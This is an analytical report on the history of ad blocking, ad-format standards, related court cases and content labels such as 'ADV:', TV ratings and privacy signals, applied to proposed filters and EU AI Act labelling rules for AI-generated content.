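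The Frankfurt researchers tested the old and new versions of four blockers: Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin. Starting in November 2024, they loaded 114 ad-supported websites ten times with each version and without any blocker, and counted the ads and trackers each version removed. On average, the new versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. Two further samples of 191 and 185 sites gave similar results. The new versions left empty boxes where ads had been more often, in 14 of 100 comparisons against 2 for the old versions.

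The finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a loss of perhaps a quarter or more of the blocking, because the reported figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.8 ads in either direction and the typical blocker removed only two or three ads per site. Much of that uncertainty comes from differences between sites, and the researchers could have reduced it by comparing the two versions site by site. The best guess is still that little changed.

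The study's more serious limit is its choice of sites. The researchers began with 195 and dropped those that used countermeasures against blockers, along with sites that redirected visitors or didn't load. They counted display ads on homepages and didn't test video ads. The study is good evidence that the new versions work on sites without such countermeasures, but it doesn't show how they perform on YouTube, where the lost flexibility would matter most.

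### Who controls the browser

A browser extension can alter the page in which a publisher's script runs, and so can change what the script sees. Storey and colleagues built a prototype that hid the blocker from detection scripts in this way, and Zhu and colleagues built one that defeated most of the detectors they tried. Even clever detection scripts are therefore unreliable, at least in browsers that give extensions this much control.

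The browser's maker can take that power away from every extension at once, which no publisher's script could do. In August 2024 uBlock Origin had more than 34 million Chrome users, and uBlock Origin Lite had about 300,000. Google's decision eventually forced all of uBlock Origin's Chrome users to switch extensions, change browsers or go without an ad blocker.

Control of the browser matters more than clever detection only up to a point. Google changed Chrome's extension rules, yet blocking on ordinary sites seems to have continued much as before. Competition is one likely reason. Firefox still supports the old framework, and a browser such as DuckDuckGo's can build in blocking without needing anyone's permission to run an extension. If Chrome had made blocking impossible, some users would have left for another browser.

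Publishers have much more control over ads in phone apps, because they also write the program that displays them. Tramèr and colleagues note that phone blockers mostly work as separate browsers or by filtering the phone's internet traffic, and that many apps resist such filtering. A person who wants to block an app's ads may have to use the website instead.

Third-party filters for AI content face two difficulties. AI videos come from the same servers as human-made ones, and people often watch them in the platform's own app. A browser extension can hide them only on the website, and only if something in the page identifies them. The platform can filter both the website and the app, so for most people the useful filters will be those that platforms choose to offer.

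A publisher that wants its ads seen also writes the page's code, so it can rename page elements, plant bait to detect blockers or stop playback. The maker of an AI video controls only the video and its description. If the platform runs the filter and wants it to work, the maker can only remove labels and provenance marks or alter the video to fool a detector.

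## Payments, industry standards and court cases

Publishers and advertising companies couldn't defeat ad blockers with code alone, so they also tried changing the ads, paying to get them through, and suing. In October 2015 Scott Cunningham of the Interactive Advertising Bureau wrote "We messed up" in a post announcing new principles for online ads, and named the spread of ad blocking as a reason to act. The principles, called LEAN, asked for light, encrypted, non-invasive ads that carried the AdChoices logo.

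So blocking changed what the industry said. It is harder to show that blocking changed the ads, because advertisers can replace a blocked format with another that is just as annoying. For example, browsers started to block pop-up windows in the early 2000s, and Internet Explorer, then the most popular, followed in 2004. Advertisers then moved the same messages into boxes that cover the text from inside the page, which pop-up blockers don't catch.

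### Acceptable Ads

eyeo launched Acceptable Ads in December 2011 and switched it on by default in Adblock Plus, although users can switch it off. Technically, it is a long list of exception rules that override the blocking rules. A company applies, eyeo checks its ads against the criteria, and if they pass, eyeo adds a rule that lets them load.

The criteria mostly concern position and size. An ad must not interrupt the text and must carry a label such as "advertisement". On desktop pages, ads above the main text can be up to 200 pixels high, ads beside it up to 350 pixels wide, and ads below it up to 400 pixels high. Together, ads can cover at most 15% of what a visitor sees before scrolling and 25% of what the visitor sees further down. The criteria exclude animation, automatic sound, pop-ups and video ads that play before a clip.

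The 15% limit is fairly tight. In a laptop window of 1,366 by 650 pixels, a standard 728-by-90 banner takes up 7.4% of the space. Adding a standard 160-by-600 column brings the total to 18.2%, which exceeds the limit even though either ad alone would not.

Most participants pay nothing, because eyeo charges only companies that gain more than 10 million extra ad views a month through the programme. Its usual fee is 30% of the extra income. The Financial Times reported in 2015 that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the advertising company Taboola were paying. In 2016 eyeo announced a marketplace for ads that already met the criteria, from which it planned to take 6% of the revenue.

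The best argument for the Acceptable Ads scheme is that a company gets the benefit of improving its own ads, instead of sharing it with every other advertiser, because only ads that meet the criteria load.

Critics call the fee a toll, because eyeo's software blocks ads and eyeo then takes a share of the income from those it lets back in. Gordon and colleagues similarly write that blockers may "inefficiently appropriate advertising revenues". eyeo answers that companies that pay must still meet the criteria. But its income depends on the ads it admits, so it gains from criteria loose enough for the largest advertising companies to meet. In 2017 it handed the criteria to a committee with members from the advertising industry and groups that represent users. eyeo still enforces the criteria and collects the fees.

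The size of the fee also matters. With a 30% fee, the site in the example of 100 users would end up with about 385, compared with 300 before anyone blocked. But in Gritckevich's model, users as a group lose once the fee exceeds about 12%.

In *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements* (2015), Walls, Kilmer and colleagues found that the exception list had grown from 9 rules in 2011 to more than 5,900, and that at least one rule applied on 59% of the 5,000 most visited sites. The list also admitted ads on 2.6 million parked domains, which are registered addresses with no real content. Ads on those pages don't help to pay for articles, although the scheme is usually defended on the grounds that it does.

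*Sheep's Clothing, Wolfish Intent* (Roongta, Jose and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify more than 1,200 ads shown in the United States and Germany. People using Adblock Plus with Acceptable Ads saw 13.6% more problematic ads, such as deceptive or inappropriate ones, than people with no blocker. The sample is modest and the classifier makes mistakes, so the figure is uncertain. But the result is plausible, because even a small, static and clearly labelled ad can promote a scam.

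Neither study shows that advertisers changed their ads to qualify for the programme. Google's search ads were already short, labelled text, so the programme could admit them without much change. Some companies probably did redesign their ads, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

Cornelius Witt, who runs communications for eyeo's blockers, argues in TechRadar's *The AI industry is about to relearn every lesson* (2026) that the conflict over ad blocking ended in a "treaty", with agreed formats and some control for users. He has an obvious interest in that view, since eyeo makes money from the arrangement. He also points to a limit of format rules. Chatbot companies can put advertising into the wording of an answer, where it has no size or position for a standard to restrict. He cites University of Michigan research in which users often failed to notice such advertising.

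### The Better Ads Standards and Chrome's filter

Google, Facebook, Procter & Gamble and several trade bodies formed the Coalition for Better Ads in September 2016. The coalition asked more than 25,000 people to compare 104 kinds of ad, and in March 2017 it published a list of those people found unacceptable. On computers, these were pop-ups, videos that start playing with sound, large ads that stay fixed on the screen, and full-page ads that make the visitor wait for a countdown. The list for phones also included flashing animation, full-screen ads that readers have to scroll past, and pages where ads take up more than 30% of the length of the main content.

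Chrome began to enforce the list of banned ad formats in February 2018. Google reviews a sample of a site's pages and works out the share of page views that contain a banned format. At first a site failed if the share was above 7.5%, and the limit fell in stages to 2.5%. A failing site had 30 days to fix the problem. After that, Chrome used rules based on EasyList to remove every ad on the site, including ads that Google had sold.

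Removing all of a site's ads in Chrome gives the site a much stronger reason to change than ordinary blocking does. Suppose a site earns 100 from ordinary ads and 20 from pop-ups, and 60% of its visitors use Chrome. If it keeps the pop-ups and Chrome removes all its ads, it earns 48. If it drops the pop-ups, it earns 100. Under ordinary blocking, a site that dropped its pop-ups would lose the 20 and win back few readers.

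Publishers mostly complied. Google reported in February 2018 that 42% of the sites that had failed were already passing. By January 2019, about two-thirds of the publishers that had ever failed were in good standing, and Chrome was filtering ads on fewer than 1% of the millions of sites reviewed. These are Google's own figures, and many sites had never used the banned formats. They are still the best evidence that the threat of blocking can change which ads publishers show, because sites changed soon after Google warned them individually.

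Ad blockers were part of the reason Google decided to filter other companies' pop-ups in Chrome. Explaining the plan in June 2017, Google's head of advertising, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said that annoying ads lead some people to block all ads, which hurts the sites that depend on them.

But Google's advertising business also gains if people feel no need for a full blocker. The first list mostly left out the formats Google earned most from, including the ads before videos that are central to YouTube's income. The coalition didn't add rules for videos under eight minutes until 2020, when it banned ads in the middle of these videos and long ads before them that viewers can't skip. Ad blocking gave Google a reason to support limits on ads, but its business interests probably influenced which ads were banned. The standards also don't address tracking, which many people with blockers want to stop.

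### Axel Springer against Adblock Plus

In October 2015 the German publisher Axel Springer barred readers with ad blockers from the website of its tabloid Bild unless they switched them off or paid €2.99 a month for a version with few ads. The company soon reported that more than two-thirds of the affected readers had switched off their blockers. Bild's traffic rank dropped after the change.

A wall against ad blockers can raise a site's income while lowering its traffic. If 25 of every 100 visits came from readers who blocked ads, and 17 of those continued without the blocker while the other 8 stopped, traffic would fall by 8% but visits that earn money would rise from 75 to 92, or by 23%. Bild's result is less certain, because the company chose which figures to publish and a site's rank also changes when other sites gain or lose visitors. The Forbes trial suggests that a site can lose more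 from readers staying away than its early figures show.

Axel Springer also went to court. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had already ruled on a similar product in 2004, when it allowed the sale of a device that skipped television advertising. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that reports on media law, the judges reasoned that viewers decided whether to switch the ads off and that the device didn't seriously threaten the broadcaster's existence.

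In 2016 an appeal court in Cologne found Adblock Plus's ad blocking lawful, but held that charging companies for whitelisting was an unlawfully aggressive business practice. In April 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for eyeo on both points. The judges again relied on the user's choice to install the program, and they noted that publishers could defend themselves by refusing access to people with blockers, as Bild had done.

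Competition law left open one possible challenge to ad blockers. In October 2019 the same court considered whether the maker of an ad blocker holds a dominant position over access to its users. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, that depends on whether websites have another commercially viable way to reach those users. The judges sent the case back to the appeal court, adding that if the company was dominant, the ad blocker could be unlawful after a full weighing of interests. On that reasoning, a blocker faces closer legal control as it becomes more popular.

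After losing under unfair competition law in 2018, Axel Springer turned to copyright, according to heise online's *Copyright*. It argues that a website's code is a computer program and that an ad blocker alters the program without permission by changing what it produces in the browser's memory. When a page arrives, the browser builds a tree of the page's elements in memory, called the DOM, and a similar tree of the rules for how they look. The blocker changes these structures, as TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not* describes, and the browser then draws the page without ads.

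Two Hamburg courts rejected the copyright claim against the ad blocker, but on July 31, 2025 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) overturned the second decision and sent the case back. According to the headnote of its ruling, *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), judges can assume copyright protection exists if there would be no unlawful infringement anyway. The Hamburg appeal court did this without making clear enough what it assumed was protected. It now has to reconsider whether copyright protects the browser's structures, which LexBlog treats as central to the case.

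The court did not find that ad blockers infringe copyright, although the title of the TCI article suggests it did. On the same day, it ruled that software for cheating in a video game doesn't infringe copyright if it changes only data that the game stores in memory. The Hamburg court has to decide whether changing a web page is different. The IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025) describes a conflict in which publishers see blockers as a threat to their existence and users consider them indispensable. Witt wrote in August 2026 that one case against ad blockers was still pending in the German courts and that almost all the others had failed.

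A victory for Axel Springer could affect much more than ad blocking. Browser extensions that hide AI-generated pictures change the same structures in memory as ad blockers, and so do many tools that translate pages or make them easier to read. A filter that a platform builds into its own site would not face such a claim, because the platform owns the page. If publishers win in court, more filtering could therefore be left to platforms.

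### Apple's private list

Apple released iOS 27, its new iPhone software, on September 14, 2026. Within a week The Trade Desk, a company through which advertisers buy space on many websites, could no longer show ads in Safari on updated devices. *Apple’s Latest Operating System Blocks The Trade Desk From Serving Ads* (Hercher, 2026) broke the story and reported that Apple was investigating. The software also blocked several companies that help advertisers recognise people across websites, including ID5, LiveRamp, Permutive and Audigent. *Apple Has Far-Reaching Plans To Block Hundreds Of Programmatic Data Companies* (Hercher, 2026) reported that many more companies would be blocked.

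Rijo (2026), in *Safari 27 blocks The Trade Desk's ads*, traced the change to 11 lines that an engineer added in February to WebKit, the open-source code on which Safari runs. The browser compares the domain of each request with a list and cancels the request if they match. Each entry covers every address under its domain. This check runs before an older one that exempts certain known trackers, so the new list overrides those exemptions.

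Apple keeps the list in a private file, so a browser built from the public code blocks nothing. Volunteers debate EasyList's rules on an open forum, but a company on Apple's list has to infer this from its failed requests. An outside review found another unannounced restriction in the test version of Safari 27, which blocked an address that Microsoft's Bing uses to track responses to ads, according to PPC Land's *Safari 27 blocks LinkedIn and Bing ad trackers by IP address*.

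By mid-October Apple had given no public explanation. The available information comes from the WebKit code, a bug report by The Trade Desk and trade journalists who rely partly on anonymous sources. Some widely repeated claims are less certain than others. IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards group, complained that Apple could add companies to the block list remotely, without notice or appeal. Rijo (2026), in *IAB Tech Lab says Apple can block ad vendors remotely*, found no confirmation that Apple could already update the list remotely, or that the block affected Macs.

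Apple was probably targeting tracking more than advertising. Its published policy opposes recognising the same person across unrelated sites, which ID5's product does. But The Trade Desk's blocked domain also delivers ads, and AppleInsider's *Apple's escalating crackdown on ad vendors is catching some innocent victims* (2026) describes that block as an apparent mistake. A test version of the software unblocked the domain 13 days after Apple first replied to the bug report, according to Rijo (2026), in *ADOTAT*. The same article covers a newsletter's unsourced claim that ID5 will stay on the list.

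Advertising companies suspect that Apple has a commercial motive for its Safari restrictions. Mathieu Roche, chief executive of ID5, said in a post that weakening ads on the web favours phone apps, where Apple can charge a 30% commission (Rijo, 2026, *ID5 faces Apple's iOS 27 Safari block*). Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages ads for websites, predicted that Apple would eventually block every system for buying ads and then charge 20% to unblock them. Rijo found no public evidence for this prediction (2026, *Raptive's Bannister links Apple's 30% App Store fee to its Safari block*), and both men work for companies that lose from the restrictions. Still, eyeo showed that charging to unblock ads can work commercially.

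The industry first advised publishers to avoid the block rather than change their ads. IAB Tech Lab urged them to sell ad space and recognize visitors on servers they control instead of in the browser, where Apple's blocklist applies. It promised gains in speed and privacy but gave no figures for them.

The German rulings relied heavily on the user's decision to install a blocker. That reasoning applies poorly to Apple's list, because people who updated their phones never chose to block The Trade Desk, and most of them probably don't know that their phones block it.

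### Who decides the exceptions to an AI filter

AI filters will need exceptions at least as much as ad blockers do. For example, a strict filter could hide a documentary because software dubbed it into another language. If ad blocking is a guide, whoever runs a widely used filter gets to decide what to let through and can sell exceptions.

An exception could be worth a lot to the maker of an AI video. In the earlier invented example, if 30 of the 100 viewers hide labelled AI videos, an exception would bring back 30 views worth 1 each, so the maker would pay up to 30 for it.

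Whether the exception also improves the videos depends on its terms. If the platform grants it only to work that meets a quality standard, the maker will spend up to 30 on meeting the standard. If the platform also takes 30% of the extra income, as eyeo does, the maker will spend only up to 21. A higher fee lowers this amount further, and a platform that sells exceptions without a standard gives the maker no reason to improve the videos.

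Quality is also harder to define in a rule than the height of a banner. The ad standards that worked covered things a reviewer can measure, and some scams still passed them. A platform might let through videos from verified accounts or its own advertisers because those are easy to check, though they have little to do with a video's quality.

Competition limited what eyeo could do. People who disliked paid exceptions could switch to uBlock Origin, which has none, and a rival to eyeo needed only a browser that accepted its extension. People who watch videos in a platform's own app can't replace its filter, so they are closer to the position of Safari users. If they disliked the filter's exceptions, they would have to turn it off or leave the platform. An early sign of the same pattern would be a platform that hides AI videos made with other companies' tools but shows those made with its own.

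## Earlier labels and signals that let people avoid content

Nobody required advertisers to help ad blockers, so volunteers had to work out which addresses served ads. Laws on AI labels require the label first, and filters can then use it. Lawmakers and standards bodies have tried similar labels and signals for online ads, junk email, television programmes and web tracking. Each time, somebody stood to lose money if people used the label or signal to avoid what it covered.

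### The word "Sponsored"

The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection regulator in the United States, holds that people must be able to recognise a paid ad as an ad. If they can't, the advertiser is liable and the publisher may be too. Two European Union directives contain similar rules. These rules are meant to stop people from being misled, but an ad blocker can also read the notices that identify ads.

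Storey and colleagues argue in *The Future of Ad Blocking* that looking for ad disclosures gives blockers a lasting advantage. The blocker still recognizes an ad that has moved to a new address, and publishers can't easily change the disclosure because most disclosures follow a standard that many companies share. The blocker also takes less work to maintain, because it needs new code only when a new kind of disclosure appears, while a filter list needs new rules for each site and advertising company.

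The researchers' Facebook tool took 63 lines of code on top of a shared library. It looked for boxes about as wide as a post or a sidebar ad, then checked them for the word "Sponsored" and a link to Facebook's page about advertising. It found all 50 ads in a test, and the researchers noticed no errors in more than six months of their own use. The public version only highlighted ads because they wanted to avoid legal trouble.

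The method misses ads that carry no disclosure. The researchers found 173 ads on 20 news sites, and 37 of them (21%) had no disclosure. They expected that share to fall, and recommended stricter enforcement of the rules on misleading ads partly because it would make blockers work better.

Facebook's desktop ads brought in about $1 billion a quarter when it began disguising them from ad blockers in August 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Storey and colleagues say the disguise contributed to a 22% rise in desktop ad income, worth about $1 billion a year, while desktop use was falling. Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers, nevertheless argued that Facebook could not win, because it had to label its ads clearly (*Facebook Can't Win Against Ad Blockers, and Here's the Proof*, MIT Technology Review).

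Facebook showed readers the label "Sponsored" but scrambled it in the page's code. BBC's *Facebook's hidden battle against ad-blockers* describes how the company split the word into pieces of one or two letters and inserted hidden letters between them, so that the code contained "SpSonSsoSredS". Volunteers who maintain uBlock Origin's rules then searched for the scrambled string, and one of them wrote on GitHub that this had worked for about two and a half months. Another rule, which relied on the name of a page element, lasted two days. At one stage Adblock Plus admitted on its blog that Facebook's sponsored posts were getting through.

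The scrambling also confused screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. Storey and colleagues had already pointed out that hiding a disclosure from software would cause this problem. The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021) cites a report that visually impaired users could not hear an intelligible label on sponsored posts for two years. Other code changes in 2019 stopped ProPublica, Mozilla and a British transparency group from collecting ads for research.

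Narayanan's argument therefore seems only half right. The rules require that people can see the label, but not that a program can find it in the code. A blocker that reads the page as an image could still find the word, but it would need more computing and make more mistakes. Requiring a machine-readable mark, as some AI labelling laws do, would make the label easier for blockers to find, provided that the platform passes the mark on to the user's software.

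Nothing in these accounts suggests that Facebook made the ads themselves less annoying in response to blockers that read the label.

### "ADV:" in the subject line

Twenty American states passed laws requiring unsolicited commercial email to carry a label in the subject line, usually "ADV:". Some of these laws covered only sexually explicit mail. An email program or provider could delete or sort every message whose subject line began with the label. The federal CAN-SPAM Act overrode the state laws from January 1, 2004, and ordered the FTC to report on whether a national label would work.

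The Federal Trade Commission's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) concluded that subject line labels would not be effective against spam. In a sample of spam that the commission's staff had studied in 2003, only 2% of messages carried the label. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because only five states, with about a twentieth of the American population, had labelling laws in force at the time. But senders couldn't tell from an address which state the reader lived in, so anyone trying to obey the five laws would have had to label everything.

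National laws weren't much more effective. South Korea required its own version of "ADV" in 2001, and senders wrote it with irregular characters, such as "A\*D\*V\*", which a simple filter would miss. Parliament outlawed the alterations in 2002. Later that year it also required an "@" sign in the subject line, because spam had not decreased. Japan required a label of five characters and a star, and its spam didn't decrease either.

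There was almost no enforcement. FTC staff contacted all 20 states and found one successful case, in California, which ended in a $2 million penalty. Missouri brought two cases but couldn't deliver the court papers to the defendants. In the invented example of the AI video, the penalty had to exceed 300 if the chance of being caught was one in ten, and it would have to exceed 30,000 if the chance was one in 1,000. For a spammer who falsifies the return address, the chance may be even lower than that.

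The FTC's main objection was that law-abiding companies would use the label and lose readers to filters, while fraudsters would leave it off and reach the inbox. *Policy-Mandated Labels Such as "Adv:" in Email Subject Headers Considered Ineffective*, a 2005 paper from the internet standards body IETF, reached a similar conclusion.

In 2003, a group of British members of parliament concluded that most unsolicited email sent within the country broke the rule that people must be able to identify it as advertising on arrival. This included email from organisations that considered themselves law-abiding.

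Email providers mostly ignored the label too. Only one, United Online, told the FTC that it had used "ADV" to filter email. The others blocked known sources of spam and used messages that customers had reported to estimate how likely each word was to appear in spam. In June 2004 Microsoft claimed that its filter was stopping 95% of the spam sent to Hotmail. Filters of this kind had the advantage of not needing the sender's cooperation.

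Jon Leibowitz, one of the FTC's five commissioners, dissented. He thought the FTC had judged the label by how well it would work against fraud, when its use was to help people sort ordinary advertising. He pointed out that the opposition to mandatory labels came from legitimate marketers, who worried that nobody would read labelled mail. As filters improved, he added, these marketers' mail made up a growing share of what reached people.

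In a hypothetical inbox of 100 unsolicited messages, 90 are fraudulent and 10 are ads that honest companies have labelled. Deleting the labelled ads removes a tenth of the messages. If a spam filter first catches 95% of the fraud, about 4.5 fraudulent messages remain, and deleting the 10 ads removes more than two-thirds of the remaining mail. Labels and detectors therefore work better together than the FTC's argument implies.

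Leibowitz also guessed that marketers who wanted to avoid the label might offer people reasons to sign up for their mail. Such offers would have been an example of the pressure to improve, but nobody could test his guess because Congress never adopted a general label. Congress did keep a label for pornography. In January 2005 the FTC brought its first case under the rule that such mail must carry the words "SEXUALLY EXPLICIT" in the subject line, according to the Pew Research Center's *Canning Spam*.

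Someone who uploads AI clips in bulk from many disposable accounts is, like a spammer, unlikely to label them. A studio that uses AI for some scenes has a reputation to protect, so, like an honest marketer, it is more likely to label its film. A filter that relies only on labels would therefore hide the studio's film and miss most of the clips.

### Television ratings and the V-chip

A 1996 law required every new television sold in the United States with a screen of at least 13 inches to contain a V-chip by January 2000. The chip reads a rating code that the broadcaster sends with the programme. It blocks nothing until a parent sets a password and a limit, and then it blocks any programme rated above that limit. For example, a limit that excludes TV-PG also excludes the stricter ratings TV-14 and TV-MA.

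Congress gave the television industry a year to design a voluntary rating system. If it didn't, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, could design one. Television executives had opposed the V-chip because they expected to lose viewers and advertising income, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011). The industry produced a system based on age, and after complaints added letters for violence, sex, strong language and suggestive dialogue. NBC was still leaving out the letters in 2000.

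Few parents used the V-chip. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001*, a survey of 800 parents, found that 40% had a television with a V-chip, but 53% of these owners didn't know they had one. Only 17% of owners, or 7% of all parents, had used it to block anything. By 2007, Kaiser put use at 15% of all parents.

In 2001, 81% of the parents surveyed were at least somewhat concerned that their children saw too much sexual content on television. Of those who believed they had no V-chip, 61% said they would use one, but 36% of those who knew they had one had used it. The most common reason for not using it was that an adult was usually nearby, though only 92 people answered that question. Surveys that ask people whether they want an AI filter probably overstate how many would use one in the same way.

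Far more parents used the ratings without the chip. In 2001, 56% had used them at some point to decide what their children could watch, which suggests that a label can matter to people who never turn on a filter.

Producers rate their own programmes, and many parents doubted the ratings' accuracy. In 2001, 40% of parents who had used the ratings said that most shows were not rated accurately, and in 2007, 39% of all parents said the same. These are parents' opinions, and a parent may call a rating wrong simply because they are stricter than the guidelines. In 2001, 34% of parents thought an independent board set the ratings, while 24% knew that the industry did.

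The industry's monitoring board, which hears complaints, began spot checks in 2020. They have led to about two changes a year, according to the Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA's *Joint Comments re TV Ratings System and the Oversight Monitoring Board* (2026). The three trade bodies take this as a sign of consistency, but it could also mean that the board checks few programmes or judges them leniently. The FCC (2026) noted that 12 of the 16 organisations listed on the board's website are media companies or trade associations they fund. It also noted complaints of "ratings creep", in which more mature material gets ratings meant for young children.

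If a third of homes have children and 15% of those use the V-chip, blocking can affect only about 5% of homes. The chip therefore gave networks little reason to underrate their shows or to make milder ones. The FCC concluded in 2007 that both the V-chip and the ratings had limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent programmes.

Ratings do seem to influence what producers make, though probably more because of advertisers and audiences than because of the V-chip. According to the Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA, executives discuss the intended age group before production, then check the script and successive cuts to make sure the programme fits it. Because the ratings have several levels, a producer can cut a scene to move from TV-14 to TV-PG. An AI label that is either present or absent has no such levels.

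Once software can block by label, people also argue over what the label should flag. In April 2026 the FCC asked whether children's programmes with transgender or non-binary themes should carry a different rating or a notice. Winslow (2026) reports in *House Dems 'Strongly Oppose' FCC Attempts to 'Censor' Transgender Content* that conservative groups and a Republican senator supported such labels, while 68 Democratic members of the House called the idea censorship. The trade bodies replied that the FCC's power to set ratings had lapsed in 1998, when it accepted their own ratings.

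### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Browser privacy signals reverse the arrangement. The user's browser sends the signal, and the website has to decide whether to act on it.

Do Not Track was a line of text, "DNT: 1", that a browser added to each request to tell a site that the user didn't want to be tracked. Firefox introduced it in 2011, and the other main browsers followed. No American law required sites to obey it. California only required them to disclose how they responded, so a site could lawfully state that it did nothing. A site that obeyed gave up income from targeted ads while its competitors kept theirs, and most sites ignored the signal. Twitter, one of the few large companies that honoured it, stopped doing so in 2017.

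In 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. This either hurt the signal's chances of adoption or gave advertisers a convenient excuse to ignore it. Advertising groups argued that they had no reason to respect a default, because it didn't express anyone's choice. The W3C, the web's main standards body, closed its working group on the signal in 2019, after it had failed to gain wide adoption. Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year because trackers could use the signal to help tell users apart.

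Global Privacy Control, which a group of privacy companies, publishers and researchers launched in 2020, works almost the same way technically, with the browser sending "Sec-GPC: 1", but some US states give it legal force. California treats the signal as a valid request to stop selling or sharing the user's personal data, and Colorado and Connecticut also require businesses to honour signals of this kind. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

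California gives businesses a small incentive to comply. A business usually has to put an opt-out link on its site, but it can omit the link if it processes the signal without putting obstacles in the user's way and explains this in its privacy policy, according to *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024).

Outsiders can check whether a site obeys an opt-out signal. Many sites store a short code that records whether the visitor has opted out of the sale of data, so researchers can visit with the signal off and then on, and see whether the code changes from "N" to "Y". *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) used this method and found sites where the code stayed at "N", which breaks California law. By November 2023, the privacy policies of 1,350 sites in its sample included wording related to such signals, and much of the increase in this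 wording came from policies that began to mention Global Privacy Control by name. Adding a sentence to a policy is easier than changing how a site handles data, so the wording is better evidence that site operators know about the signals than that they obey them.

*Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) tested the websites of about 2,070 American banks and found that only 64, or 3%, respected the signal, while 60% set marketing cookies from other companies. Most of these banks probably broke no law, since much of their data is covered by federal financial-privacy rules and exempt in California. The result still gives some indication of how many businesses honour a signal when they don't clearly have to.

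The signal protects data but doesn't remove ads. A site that obeys it can still show ads chosen for the page instead of the person, so it loses less revenue than it would to an ad blocker. That may be part of the reason a legal duty to obey it was politically possible.

### Honest labels and popular filters

The cases differ on four points that seem likely to matter for AI labels.

| Case | Who applies the label or signal | What honesty or obedience costs | Is filtering on by default? | Who enforces |
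|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | The site or platform showing the ad | Ads lost to blockers that read the label | No, users install a blocker | Regulators, against advertisers and publishers |
| "ADV:" | The sender | Readers who delete labelled mail | No, and few providers offered it | State officials, who could seldom find the sender |
| TV ratings | The producer or network | Viewers in the few homes that block | No, parents set up the chip | Mostly the industry's own board |
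| Do Not Track | The user's browser | Income from tracking | Only in Internet Explorer 10 | Nobody |
| Global Privacy Control | The user's browser | Income from selling or sharing data | In some privacy browsers | State officials, who can identify the site |

Filters that are on by default give publishers more reason to mislabel their content. The V-chip was off unless a parent set it up, and few did, so networks had little reason to mislabel their shows. A filter that is on by default would reach far more people, so publishers would lose far more of their audience by labeling honestly. Five cases can't prove this, especially since they differ in many other ways, but the earlier arithmetic on leaving off labels supports the same conclusion. If an AI filter is turned on for everyone, labels will probably become less reliable soon afterwards unless somebody checks them.

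A default can also weaken the legal standing of a signal. Colorado has tried to avoid a repeat of the dispute over Internet Explorer by barring a browser that comes with a device from sending the opt-out signal unless the user turns it on. Installing a browser sold as a privacy tool counts as choosing to send the signal. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer the setting, but not to turn it on by default. Rules for AI filters could likewise require platforms to offer a filter and let each person decide whether to use it.

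Enforcement worked best against businesses that officials could find. Sephora, television networks and Facebook all have known addresses and reputations to protect. An anonymous uploader abroad has neither, which is a reason to make platforms responsible for labeling. Facebook can label its ads reliably because its sales records show which posts somebody paid for, but a video platform has equally good records only for videos made with its own AI tools.

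## Rules that require AI labels, and how far they are followed

A company that runs an AI generator knows that all its output is AI-made, no matter who uploads it. The European Union's broadest marking requirement applies to these companies. Some other governments also impose duties on platforms and uploaders.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains two duties, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The first falls on providers, the companies that offer systems for generating audio, images, video or text. They must put a machine-readable provenance mark on the output, though it doesn't have to be visible to people. Tools are exempt if they only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

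The second duty falls on deployers, the businesses and organisations that use these systems. They must visibly disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

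A lot of AI slop therefore needs no visible label. A cartoon of a talking pineapple isn't a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for something real. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, points out that the Act also excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who posts clips purely as a hobby isn't a deployer. The visible label is meant to prevent deception, so people who want to hide AI videos because they find them dull have to rely on the machine-readable mark.

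The visible-label duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The marking duty started the same day for generators new to the market, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July, gave older generators until December 2 (law firm Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Companies that miss the deadline now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Content that was circulating before August 2 needs no mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where possible (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). A filter that relies on marks will miss much of this older content.

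### The code of practice

The Act doesn't specify a marking technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) provides the details. It is voluntary, but CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports wide support, and the signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that sign can expect regulators to check mainly whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way and should expect closer questioning, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

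Providers that sign the Code must generally attach a digitally signed record (metadata) to the file and embed a watermark, a pattern in the picture, sound or text that people can't perceive. The Code requires both because its drafters concluded that no single technique was good enough. Text on a web page can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and passages shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) are exempt.

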